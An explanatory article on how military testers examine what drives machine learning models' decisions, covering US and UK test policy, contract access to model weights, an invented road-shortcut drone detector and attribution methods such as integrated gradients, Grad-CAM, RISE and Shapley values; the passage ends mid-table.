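# Examining how machine learning models reach decisions in military test and evaluation

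## Why testers look inside a machine learning model

Test and evaluation is the planned measurement of a military system and the judgement of what the results mean for its use. Armed forces do this before they field equipment, mostly by observing it from the outside. They fly the aircraft or fire the missile and record what happens. This approach works poorly for machine learning models, which are software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model may pick out vehicles for a drone, help control an aircraft in flight or summarise intelligence reports. A test team can measure what the model does in only a small part of the conditions it will meet in use, so the team also wants evidence of why the model produces its outputs.

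### Developmental and operational testing

The United States publishes its testing policy in more detail than most countries, and it splits testing into two main phases. Developmental testing happens while a system is being designed and built. Contractors and government testers both carry it out, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Engineers and the programme manager use the results to decide whether the design meets its specification, what to fix, and whether the system is ready for a harder test.

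Operational testing is that harder test, and only the government conducts it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules. Typical military users operate the system, in the form that will be built or fielded, under realistic combat conditions. An independent agency in each military department runs the test and reports directly to the head of the service. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would support the system on real missions. The agency judges whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions (effectiveness) and whether the unit can keep the system working in the field, given its reliability, upkeep, training and safety (suitability). The initial operational test informs the decision to start full-rate production in a major weapon programme, or to field the software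 in a software programme.

A developmental team might ask whether a drone's camera software finds trucks at the range specified in the contract, while an operational team would ask whether a platoon using that drone finds the enemy.

In the Air Force, the two phases have traditionally not overlapped. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes this arrangement and concludes that it fails for AI (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). Developers retrain a deployed model as conditions change, and each new version has to be evaluated, so there is no final version to pass from one phase to the next. The Defense Department's 2024 instruction partly addresses this by providing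 for more frequent follow-on operational tests of AI-enabled systems that will keep evolving.

Independent oversight of late-stage testing has meanwhile shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the services. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that staffing had recovered only to 45 by that September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list for ordinary reasons such as finished testing or cancellation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the office had lost capacity to oversee even the 173. It identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon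 going undetected. If fewer outside assessors examine a system late in testing, more depends on what testers learned about it earlier.

### Weights, activations, outputs and gradients

Many of these models are neural networks, and a neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. For an image, the chain starts with the brightness of each pixel. A unit in the network takes some of those numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple rule. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero. A unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and weights of 1.5 and −1 would compute

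*a* = max(0, 1.5*x*₁ − *x*₂).

If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the result is 1.15. This result is an activation, a number the network computes while processing one particular input. Other units take it as an input, and this continues layer after layer until the last layer produces the output, which for a detector might be a score of 0.93 for "vehicle". The activations change with every image, while the weights stay the same.

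A gradient is a slope that measures how much one number in the chain would change if another changed slightly. In the example, raising *x*₁ from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the activation from 1.15 to 1.30, so the gradient with respect to *x*₁ is 1.5. Developers use gradients to train the network. They compute how its error on a set of examples would change with each weight, adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times. Testers can use the same calculation, with the weights fixed, to find which pixels the output is most sensitive to. The result holds only for the input tested. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.9, the total in the example is −0.6 and the activation is zero. A small change to *x*₁ leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient is zero, even though the unit depends on *x*₁ for other inputs.

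Anyone who has the model's file can read all of this, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In an ordinary statistical regression, a coefficient might give the fuel burned per extra tonne of load. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, points out that the weights of a machine learning model generally have no such plain meaning. Some image models have hundreds of millions of weights, and some language models have billions.

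### Why test points no longer vouch for the space between them

Testers have never been able to try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions (altitude, sun angle, haze and so on) with three settings each make 59,049 combinations. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, one of the service's main flight test units, flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies committee. At one combination per mission, it would need about 31 years to test them all.

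When testers cannot test every combination of conditions, they traditionally use a designed experiment. They pick a modest number of well-spread combinations, measure performance at each, fit a smooth surface through the results and use it to interpolate performance at the untested combinations. This works if the system's response is continuous and if the scatter at the tested points gives a fair idea of how wrong the surface can be between them. Physical systems mostly meet these conditions. Where they don't, testers can use theory to decide where to look. For example, aircraft testers know that behaviour changes abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, so they put extra test points there.

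The Department of Defense guidebook's central argument is that machine learning violates both assumptions. A very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Regions of poor performance may be scattered throughout the operating range rather than confined to its edges, where a tester would expect them, and in most cases no theory predicts where they are. A designed experiment therefore tends to make the system look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. Tests are also hard to repeat, because a team can seldom recreate field conditions exactly enough to give the model the same input.

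How often a given model jumps in this way has to be measured. The guidebook says only that responses are "not always" smooth. The same Department of Defense office makes a stronger claim on its undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, where it describes the changes as often chaotic. The weaker claim is enough here, because a team that cannot rule out jumps cannot rely on the fitted surface, even if the model turns out to be smooth.

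The guidebook's first remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance with different methods. A designed experiment can still measure the average. For the worst case, testers run a search that uses each result to choose the next input, looking for failures between the experiment's planned points. Existing tools for this search must run in an accredited simulation. Mathematical proof can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error, but early attempts to do this for neural networks were difficult to scale to larger networks.

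All of that tests the model only from the outside. The argument for also looking inside is that a model can do well by luck when the test cases are few and the possible inputs are many. The guidebook therefore seeks assurance that the model decides "for the right reasons".

### An invented example: the vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants a detector, mounted on a small drone, that reports whether a camera image contains a vehicle. The developer delivers two versions. The vehicle-based version responds to the vehicle's outline, wheels and shadow. The road-based version responds to the road beneath the vehicle and reports a vehicle whenever the image contains a road. Nobody planned this, but the training images came from an exercise area where drivers kept to the roads, so roads predicted vehicles well enough for the model to learn to rely on them. A feature like this, which gives the right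 answer in the training data but not reliably in use, is called a shortcut.

The test team has 1,000 images from the same exercise area, half of which show a vehicle. Later the army takes the drone to a region where crews park in fields and along tree lines, leaving the roads empty. We assume the vehicle-based version gets nine images in ten right on any kind of ground.

| What the image shows | Exercise area | New region | Vehicle-based version | Road-based version |
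|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a road | 450 images | 100 images | 90% right | all right |
| Vehicle off the road | 50 images | 400 images | 90% right | all wrong |
| Empty road | 50 images | 200 images | 90% right | all wrong |
| Open ground, no vehicle | 450 images | 300 images | 90% right | all right |
| **Overall score** | | | **90%, then 90%** | **90%, then 40%** |

In the exercise area, each of the two versions finds 450 of the 500 vehicles and raises 50 false alarms, so they score the same on the usual measures. Let *p* be the share of vehicle images that contain a road, and *q* the share of vehicle-free images that don't. With equal numbers of the two kinds of image, the road-based version scores (*p* + *q*)/2. It scores 90% in the exercise area, where *p* and *q* are both 0.9, and 40% in the new region, where they are 0.2 and 0.6. The vehicle-based version's score does not depend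 on *p* or *q*.

More test images of the same kind would therefore not help. Ten thousand of them would only make the 90% figure more precise for both versions. Withholding the images from the developer would not help either if they came from the same flights, because *p* and *q* would be the same. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) gives the general principle that measurements of a model's performance hold for operations only if the data represent operating conditions. It adds that full coverage of those conditions is the hardest property of a dataset to achieve.

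Splitting the score by type of ground would have exposed the shortcut without any look inside the model, since one version is right on 45 of the 50 exercise images of vehicles off the road and the other on none. But a tester would have had to think of the ground first. The cause could as easily have been the time of day, the season, the camera height or the dust behind a moving truck, and most test sets have no labels for most of these. If the drivers in the exercise area had never left the road, there would have been no off-road images to score separately. With evidence about what drives the model's output, the team knows which split to make and which trial to fly.

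The example is simplified. A real network would probably use both the vehicle and the road, so its score would drop somewhat in the new region but not completely.

### Kinds of evidence and kinds of explanation

The scores in the table are behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Internal evidence concerns the features, internal states or computations that produced an output. It can come from reading activations or gradients, but estimates from controlled changes to the input also count. For example, if a tester replaces the road in an image with grass, leaves the truck unchanged, and the vehicle score drops from 0.93 to 0.10, she has learned something about which feature the output depended on.

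Her finding explains the model's decision on one image, which is what an investigator wants after a particular false alarm. To claim that the version relies on roads in general, she needs an explanation of the whole model, and that takes many images, including some without roads. Some techniques can explain either a single decision or the whole model. In drop column, which the Department of Defense guidebook lists, the analyst removes one input variable, retrains the model and measures how much the output changes, either for a single case or averaged over the test set. The average can hide a minority of cases in which the variable alone determined the output. The result also describes the retrained model, which is similar to the fielded one but may have learned to use other variables in place of the missing one.

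Some models need no separate explanation. A short decision tree that flags any object between four and ten metres long and at least five degrees warmer than the ground is interpretable by design, because a tester can read the rule and see why it flagged an object. This is true only if the rule is short and its inputs are meaningful to a person. A tester would learn very little from reading a formula with a weight for each of a million pixels, even though the mathematics is simple.

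A detector that works from raw pixels is rarely so readable, so the team has to add an explanation after training. That explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Many such methods, including the gradient-based ones behind saliency maps (pictures of which regions affected the output), describe how the output responds to small changes around one input. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, fits a straight-line approximation to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of an image. Both are informative to the extent that the model behaves smoothly near that input. Designed experiments assume the same smoothness on a larger scale, and a model whose output jumps between two test flights may also jump between two nearly identical pictures.

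## Deciding what to ask of the model and securing access

Before using any of these techniques, a test team needs a question that a test result could answer and enough access to the model to run the test. The team has to settle both before the programme signs a contract, because the contract determines what the supplier must hand over. Under American and British policy, teams should consider how far people can understand a model's decisions, but they have to work out the question and negotiate much of the access themselves.

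### What the American manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the US rules for operational tests of AI. When a test agency judges a system's effectiveness and suitability, it must draw on an evaluation of the system's safety, security and interpretability as well as its performance on missions. The manual defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions.

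The manual sets no required score and no method for measuring one. It also does not specify who must understand the decisions, or how well. One agency could meet the requirement by asking a few operators whether the display made sense to them, while another could spend months studying the network's activations. Each programme has a test strategy, the approved document that sets out what the team will test, when and for which decisions. The strategy must cover accuracy and similar measures, but its required contents do not include interpretability by name, so a team that wants to test interpretability has to add it.

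The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual therefore covers a vehicle detector, but not a flight controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator or a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since test plans under the manual must account for "hallucinations", a fault typical of language models. A team testing an excluded model can borrow the manual's provisions but can't cite them as a requirement.

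The programme manager must ensure that the operational test agency can use the training data, the records describing those data and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also make the trained model and the associated data rights available to the working group that plans the tests. When the programme draws up its contracts, the testers advise on obtaining the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and units), weights and training settings, as well as access to the developer's computing environment.

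Under the manual, contract terms should give testers enough detail "to evaluate developer's model performance results". A supplier could argue that checking an accuracy figure requires only a runnable copy of the model, not access to its activations. A programme that wants evidence from the model's internals should therefore state that purpose in the contract.

### The state of policy and oversight in 2026

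The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the oversight office that lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of director, wrote that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". His introduction gives no date for the overhaul and no details about AI.

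Until that happens, the 2024 AI manual appears to remain in force. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has continued to build on the existing rules. In February it added *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) to the same numbered series of manuals, though that manual covers a different subject. Another Department of War instruction, on testing cyber capabilities, still relies on the general operational test instruction that the AI manual implements. This evidence is indirect, so a team should check the department's directives website before citing the AI manual in a test strategy.

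Fewer people now check how testers apply these rules. DOT&E reviews the test strategies of the programmes it oversees and decides whether they may depart from the manual. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. In 2026 Military Times put the earlier number of authorised civilian posts at 126, but GAO's table adds up to 89 in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that 94 people actually worked there, 82 of them civilians. The group that covers land systems, which would probably oversee an army's drone, had 19 authorised posts before the order, 4 just after it and 5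 by January 2026, according to GAO.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

In its current position, DOT&E is unlikely to correct a test strategy that omits access to the model. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 28 test strategies and rejected one. It often attached conditions to its approval, but the common ones in its annual report concern simulation, resources, survivability and the coverage of operating conditions, not access to a model's internals. This is weak evidence about AI programmes, since many of the 28 strategies may have had no AI component. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, DOT&E acknowledges a shortage of skills, calls for more expertise in software integration and data analytics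 to test AI-enabled systems, and plans a study of the gaps in the department's test workforce.

### How British policy differs

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to more kinds of model. Its examples include reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and language models in personnel software, as well as object detection. It excludes low-risk office tools and public search engines. The first part is public, and the ministry still called it its principal framework for AI after the Strategic Defence Review of 2025. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory.

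JSP 936 uses "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice. All models should be interpretable to a degree that suits their use, and staff must identify each group that deals with the AI and work out how much understanding that group needs. For a vehicle detector, the drone's operator needs to know when to doubt a report, while a tester needs to know which features of an image produce one. This requirement is a better starting point than the American definition because it makes the team decide who has to understand what.

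The ministry also accepts that people may find it difficult or impossible to explain how a neural network reached a particular decision. It emphasises performance instead, and therefore testing. The two versions of the vehicle detector, which scored equally in the exercise area, show the danger of relying on test scores. JSP 936 partly guards against this by requiring staff to demonstrate the AI across its operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which it should work, including realistic rare cases. But testers may not be able to list every condition that matters, and the ministry warns in its rules on synthetic data that AI can respond to different features from those a person would use.

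The British wording on contracts is softer than the American. Ministry teams should consider access to data, algorithms and models over the system's life when they set contract terms, and may have to develop their own ways of checking a system if the supplier's evidence falls short. But the ministry must not adopt an AI system if the remaining uncertainty about it presents too much risk.

### Turning "is it interpretable?" into a test

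Neither document contains a question that a test could answer. A team that asks whether a detector is interpretable is likely to get opinions, and a supplier can always respond with a picture or a paragraph. A testable question has three parts: a hypothesis about what the model relies on, an observation that could count against it, and a decision that depends on the result. The team should write down all three before it runs anything, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the outcome.

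For the invented vehicle detector, the hypothesis could come from the data card, a short dataset description that the American manual requires in each test strategy. Suppose that, according to the card, every training image came from the exercise area, where traffic stays on the roads. The team then suspects that the detector relies on roads so heavily that it will miss vehicles parked in fields.

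To find out, the team swaps road for grass in all 450 exercise images of a vehicle on a road and counts how many of the vehicles the detector still finds. Some drop may be acceptable. Since policy gives no threshold, the team can derive one from the mission. Suppose the army needs the detector to find at least 80% of the vehicles in the new region, where one vehicle in five is on a road. If the detector finds a share *r* of the vehicles on roads and a share *s* of those off them, the requirement is

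0.2*r* + 0.8*s* ≥ 0.8.

If *r* is 0.9, *s* must be at least 0.775, so the detector must still find about 349 of the 450 vehicles after the edit, compared with about 405 before it.

The team also has to allow for chance. With 450 independent images, a margin of about three percentage points on either side gives roughly 95% confidence in the conclusion. The team would treat a count of 364 or more as evidence that the dependence on roads is tolerable, and 334 or fewer as evidence that it is too strong. If the count fell in between, the team would collect more images. The vehicle-based version would score about 405 and the road-based version zero. Images from a single flight resemble one another, so a real team would need a wider margin or images from more flights.

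The result must be able to change what someone does. If the count is 334 or fewer, the team could fly its next trial over fields and tree lines, and the programme could postpone its decision on fielding the detector until it has the results of that trial. If the count is 364 or more, the team could use those flying hours to test another suspected cue, such as the dust behind a moving truck. If the programme manager would field the detector whatever the count, the team should work on a different question.

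This test can mislead in two ways. First, the editing may leave traces that confuse the detector, causing the count to drop even if the detector doesn't rely on roads. The team can check for this by editing an equally large patch of open ground instead and seeing whether the count still falls. Second, a high count shows only that the detector doesn't depend on the road. It might still depend on the season or the camera height, so the team should also delete the vehicle and keep the road. If the detector still reports a vehicle, it is responding to something else in the picture.

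### What each level of access permits

The road test needs very little access, because the team only submits images and counts the answers. The team needs more access when it has no particular cue in mind or wants to know how the model processes a feature. The table shows four common levels of access, each of which includes what the levels above it offer.

| What the team gets | What it can do | Main limit |
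|---|---|---|
| Queries only: "vehicle" or "no vehicle" for each image | Score the model by type of ground; edit images and count the answers that change | Misses any effect too small to change an answer |
| Outputs with confidence scores | Measure partial dependence, such as a fall from 0.93 to 0.60; cover parts of an image in turn; fit a LIME approximation | Takes many queries per image and shows no activations |
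| Weights and gradients | Compute the sensitivity to every pixel at once; read activations, alter them and observe the output | Does not show which misleading patterns the training data contained |
| Weights plus training data | Count how often roads accompany vehicles; look for overlap with the test images; retrain without a suspected cue | Retraining also needs the developer's settings and enough computing power |

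Confidence scores can partly replace gradients, but using them takes longer. If the drone's camera produces images of 640 by 480 pixels, a team without the weights would have to change 307,200 pixels one at a time to estimate the model's sensitivity to each. At 30 images a second, this takes nearly three hours for a single picture. With the weights, software can compute all the gradients in one backward calculation through the network, which typically takes about as long as processing a few images. A team that has only scores can get a coarser map by covering one square of 32 by 32 pixels at a time. This takes 300 queries, or ten seconds, and would probably be enough to show that the model relies on a road. It would be much less useful for a cue spread over the whole picture, such as haze.

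However, the team cannot read the detector's activations by querying it and needs the weights to do so. With the weights, the team can also train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen piece of information from the activations, such as whether the image contains a road. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the detector may not use it.

Training data can be more useful than weights. A tester with no knowledge of neural networks can count how many training images with vehicles also contain a road, and that count would have pointed to the shortcut. The count shows only what the model could have learned, so the team still has to test what the model did learn. Someone also has to see both the training data and the independent test dataset to confirm that they share no instances, as the American manual requires.

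The team must also make sure it is examining the right model. Suppliers often compress a network to fit the small processor on a drone, for example by rounding the weights, and this can change the network's behaviour. The manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of this compression. A team that has both versions can run the same images through each and compare the answers. Every team should also record exactly which trained model it examined, because retraining on the same data can produce a different one.

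### Secrecy, classified data and remote services

Suppliers have good reason to withhold a model's weights, since anyone who has them can copy the product. The same problem came up in ExamAI, a research project on auditing AI in civilian machinery. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports the project's discussions with industry and others, treats the conflict between protecting intellectual property and showing safety as a fundamental issue. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. One option in the paper is to divide the case into modules and let the supplier hide the contents of its own modules. This would protect the supplier, but a military tester might then have to accept the claim she wanted to check, such as that a detector responds to vehicles and not to roads.

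A better compromise is to let government testers run their own tools on the supplier's premises and take away the results, while the supplier keeps the files. But the supplier's staff may see the test images and learn what the testers suspect. A neutral laboratory would reduce that risk but would take time and money to arrange. In Britain, JSP 936 recommends finding other ways to understand the model sufficiently when there are well-founded reasons against full visibility.

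Under the British rules, a model built from classified data must carry at least the same classification as the data, and combining many items of data may raise it further. If a company sells an unclassified detector and the army retrains it on classified imagery, the company's engineers may lack the clearance to see the new weights and so be unable to help the testers interpret them. The testers also need a secure room and analysis software on a classified network. DOT&E staff told GAO that cuts to secure workspace had hampered their oversight of classified work. A team can rehearse its methods on a stand-in model with the same architecture and unclassified training images. The rehearsal shows whether the tools run, but not which shortcuts the real model learned, because the two models were trained on different images.

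Some suppliers keep the model on their own computers and sell access over a network, as many do with large language models. The test team can then only query the model and see its outputs, perhaps with confidence scores. The supplier may also change the model after the test, so that the results no longer describe the model in use. Every query also reveals a test input to the supplier. The American manual forbids sharing the independent test dataset with developers, so a team that sends it to a developer's server could break the rule by running the test. Installing a fixed copy of the model on a government network solves both problems, and may give the team the weights as well. If the supplier refuses, the team should state in the test strategy which questions it will be unable to answer.

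A contract that anticipates these problems would cover the following:

- the architecture, weights, training settings and training data, with the right to use them to examine how the model reaches its outputs as well as to check its scores
- both the original network and the compressed version that the system will carry
- permission for government testers to run their own tools, alter inputs and activations, retrain copies for testing and keep the results
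- notice before any change to the model, with continued access to the version that the team tested
- a place to do the work, with agreed computing power, clearances and rules on who may see the test images

The government will probably pay more for these terms, and a small programme may not need them all. If testers already suspect a few specific cues and the supplier allows unlimited queries, they may be able to answer most of their questions with edited images. Paying is easier to justify when the operating conditions are hard to list or the consequences of a wrong output are severe.

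### Choosing a model that people can read

A programme could avoid some of this trouble by buying a model that is interpretable by design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of such models for high-stakes decisions, argues that an explanation added after training cannot match the model everywhere, because one that did would be the model itself. She also argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as an object's length, speed or temperature, contrary to the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

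Many military models have inputs of this kind. One might predict engine failures from vibration, oil temperature and hours flown, and another might classify radar tracks by speed and altitude. The argument is harder to apply to a detector that works from raw pixels. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a tester might see that the model matched one patch to a picture of a wheel. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and the tester can't see why it scored the two as similar.

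A supplier can also split the task between a neural network and a short rule. For example, the network estimates an object's length and temperature and detects whether it has wheels, and the rule uses those outputs to decide whether the object is a vehicle. The tester can read the rule to see which outputs affect the decision, then check each one against the real object. She still has to examine the network, because it might infer wheels from the presence of a road.

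Where a readable model does cost accuracy, the programme can compare that cost with the risk of a hidden shortcut. Suppose a readable detector gets 86% of images right on any kind of ground. An opaque detector gets 90% right in the new region if it relies on vehicles, but only 40% if it relies on roads. If *h* is the probability that it relies on roads, its expected score there is

90 − 50*h*.

The readable detector does better on average if *h* is above 0.08, so giving up four percentage points of accuracy is worthwhile to avoid a shortcut that has more than an 8% chance of being present. If the readable detector scored only 70%, that chance would have to exceed 40%. Good evidence from a test such as the road edit can lower *h* below the break-even point, so a programme can reduce the risk either by accepting a less accurate model or by examining the opaque one more thoroughly. This calculation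 assumes that the readable detector has no shortcut and that all errors do equal harm. A commander who fears missed vehicles more than false alarms would need to give them more weight.

The programme can measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model if it requires each bidder to submit one alongside its preferred model and scores both on the independent test dataset. It can buy the readable model if the gap is small, while a large gap gives it a documented reason to choose the opaque one and pay for the access needed to examine it. The test images must include conditions like those of the new region, because otherwise a detector that relied entirely on roads could beat the readable one by four points.

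## Finding what drives an image classifier or target detector

The road-for-grass test works only if the team already suspects the road. Otherwise, the team can start with an attribution, which scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Software usually displays these scores over the image as a saliency map. The common methods differ in how much access to the model they need, how long they take, and whether they can handle a detector's boxes. None of them proves that the model works the way the map suggests, so the team should treat the map as a hypothesis and test it separately.

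An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a target detector usually also draws a box around each object it finds. The invented drone detector reports only whether a vehicle is present, so for this purpose it is a classifier.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A plain gradient misses any feature that has already pushed the output to its ceiling. Take a model whose vehicle score is

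*F* = min(1, 1.5*v* + 0.5*r*),

where *v* and *r* run from 0 to 1 and measure how clearly the vehicle and the road show up. If both are 1, the total is 2 and the score stops at 1. Fading either feature slightly changes nothing, so both gradients are zero, even though the score comes entirely from these two features.

Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline, an image meant to contain no information, such as a black frame. The software blends the baseline into the real image in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. The contribution of pixel *i* is

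*Cᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*,

where *x* is the image, *b* is the baseline and *t* is the fraction of the way from one to the other. In words, it is the change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the way. In the example, the score reaches its ceiling halfway. The gradients are 1.5 and 0.5 up to that point and zero after it, so they average 0.75 for the vehicle and 0.25 for the road. The contributions add up to 1, the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. They should always add up to that difference, so a tester who finds a mismatch knows that she needs smaller steps.

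The method requires access to the model's weights, and a run typically takes between a few dozen and a few hundred steps. If computing the gradient for each step takes as long as processing three images normally, 100 steps take ten seconds on a computer that processes 30 images a second.

The choice of baseline can hide a cue. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets a contribution of zero, whatever the model does with it. With a black baseline, a vehicle's dark shadow gets a contribution near zero even if the model depends on it. Testers can repeat the run with grey and random-noise baselines to see whether the map changes.

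Grad-CAM is faster and coarser. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and record where each pattern occurs. A late layer may hold hundreds of these records, called feature maps, each a small grid of activations. One might respond to wheels and another to long straight edges. For each feature map *Aₖ*, the software averages the gradient of the class score *y* over the grid's *Z* cells, which gives a weight:

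*wₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and discards negative totals:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *wₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*)).

If the edge map has a weight of 0.6 and an activation of 2 in some cell, and the wheel map has a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 1, the cell scores 1.5, with 1.2 coming from the edge map. The finished picture shows only the total score for each cell, not how much each map contributed.

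The map needs only one gradient, so computing it takes about a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above. But the last grid for a 640 by 480 image is often only 20 cells by 15, and each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels. A truck 25 pixels long can fit inside one cell along with the road beneath it, and the tester then can't tell from the map which of the two mattered.

### Testing for a named concept

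Both methods show where in an image the model is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. A highlighted patch over a truck could mean that the model is responding to the wheels, the shadow or the edge of the road. Concept activation vectors instead start from a concept that a person can name.

To test for "road", the team collects perhaps 100 images of roads and 100 other images, runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the road side. For each test image of a vehicle, the team computes the gradient *g* of the vehicle score with respect to the same activations, and multiplies the two:

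*S* = *g* · *v*.

With only two activations, a vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.1) give *S* = 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. The positive result means a small shift towards "road" would raise the vehicle score. If *S* is positive in 420 of 450 vehicle images, the model's score for the concept is 93%.

The classifier in the middle of this procedure is a probe. The gradient adds evidence that the output is sensitive to the concept, which a probe alone does not provide. However, the percentage reflects only the direction of each effect, not its size, so 93% could describe a strong dependence or a trivial one. The team should also repeat the procedure with vectors trained on two random sets of images, because a score of 93% means little if those vectors score as high. If all the road pictures were sunny, the vector may partly represent sunshine.

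Setup takes a few hundred model runs, and each test image then needs one gradient computation. Most of the effort goes into collecting good example images.

### Covering parts of the image at random

A team that gets only confidence scores can cover the picture one square at a time, as described earlier, or use RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which applies many random masks, each hiding a different scatter of patches. The saliency of pixel *p* is

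*S*(*p*) = (1/*Nq*) Σ *Mₖ*(*p*) × *f*(*I*, *Mₖ*),

where *N* is the number of masks, *q* is the chance that a pixel stays visible, *Mₖ*(*p*) is 1 if mask *k* leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and *f* is the score for image *I* under that mask. This is roughly the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. If the vehicle score averages 0.6 when a patch of road is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, the road matters to the model.

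Each mask requires another run of the model. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to one of the Pentagon's shared tools, says a reasonable map needs 1,000 or more masks. At 30 images a second, 1,000 masks take about 33 seconds per picture, or more than nine hours for a test set of 1,000 pictures. In the tutorial's example, the map of a detected person is noisy with 200 masks but highlights the face, arms and foot with 1,000. Small objects need more masks, so testing a drone's camera from high altitude takes longer. OpenTeams recommends running the tool only on a few interesting images, such as those where two models disagree.

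The colour of the masks matters too. Black masks may have little effect on a model that detects white objects on a dark background, while white masks could look like the objects. OpenTeams advises filling the masks with the dataset's average grey.

RISE needs a single score to track, but a detector returns a list of boxes, and the list can change with every mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method for detectors under the name D-RISE. The tester picks one detection, and for each masked image the software looks for the new detection that most resembles it. The resemblance is the product of three numbers:

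similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class scores × confidence that the box holds an object.

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap is 0.8, the class similarity is 0.95 and the confidence is 0.9, their product is 0.68. If covering part of the road shifts the box sideways and cuts the overlap to 0.2, the product drops to 0.17 even though the label hasn't changed. D-RISE therefore shows what the detector uses to place the box as well as what it uses to name the object.

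The formula does not require the chosen detection to come from the model. A tester can enter the true box and label of a vehicle that the detector missed and see which parts of the image help or hinder a correct detection. Petsiuk and colleagues also average the maps for each class, which can reveal a bias that recurs across many images.

### Dividing up a radar classifier's score

Masking one region at a time can understate the importance of two regions that carry the same information, because the model can still use the one left visible. Shapley values, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players, address this by averaging each region's effect on the model's output over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

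Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes received along an aircraft's path. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the beam can't reach. Clutter is the radar term for echoes from the surrounding ground. A hypothetical classifier's confidence in the correct vehicle type is 0.5 with the target alone, 0.1 with the shadow alone and 0.4 with the clutter alone. It is 0.6 with target and shadow, 0.8 with target and clutter, 0.5 with shadow and clutter, 0.9 with all three and 0 with none.

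| Order in which the regions appear | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.45** | **0.10** | **0.35** |

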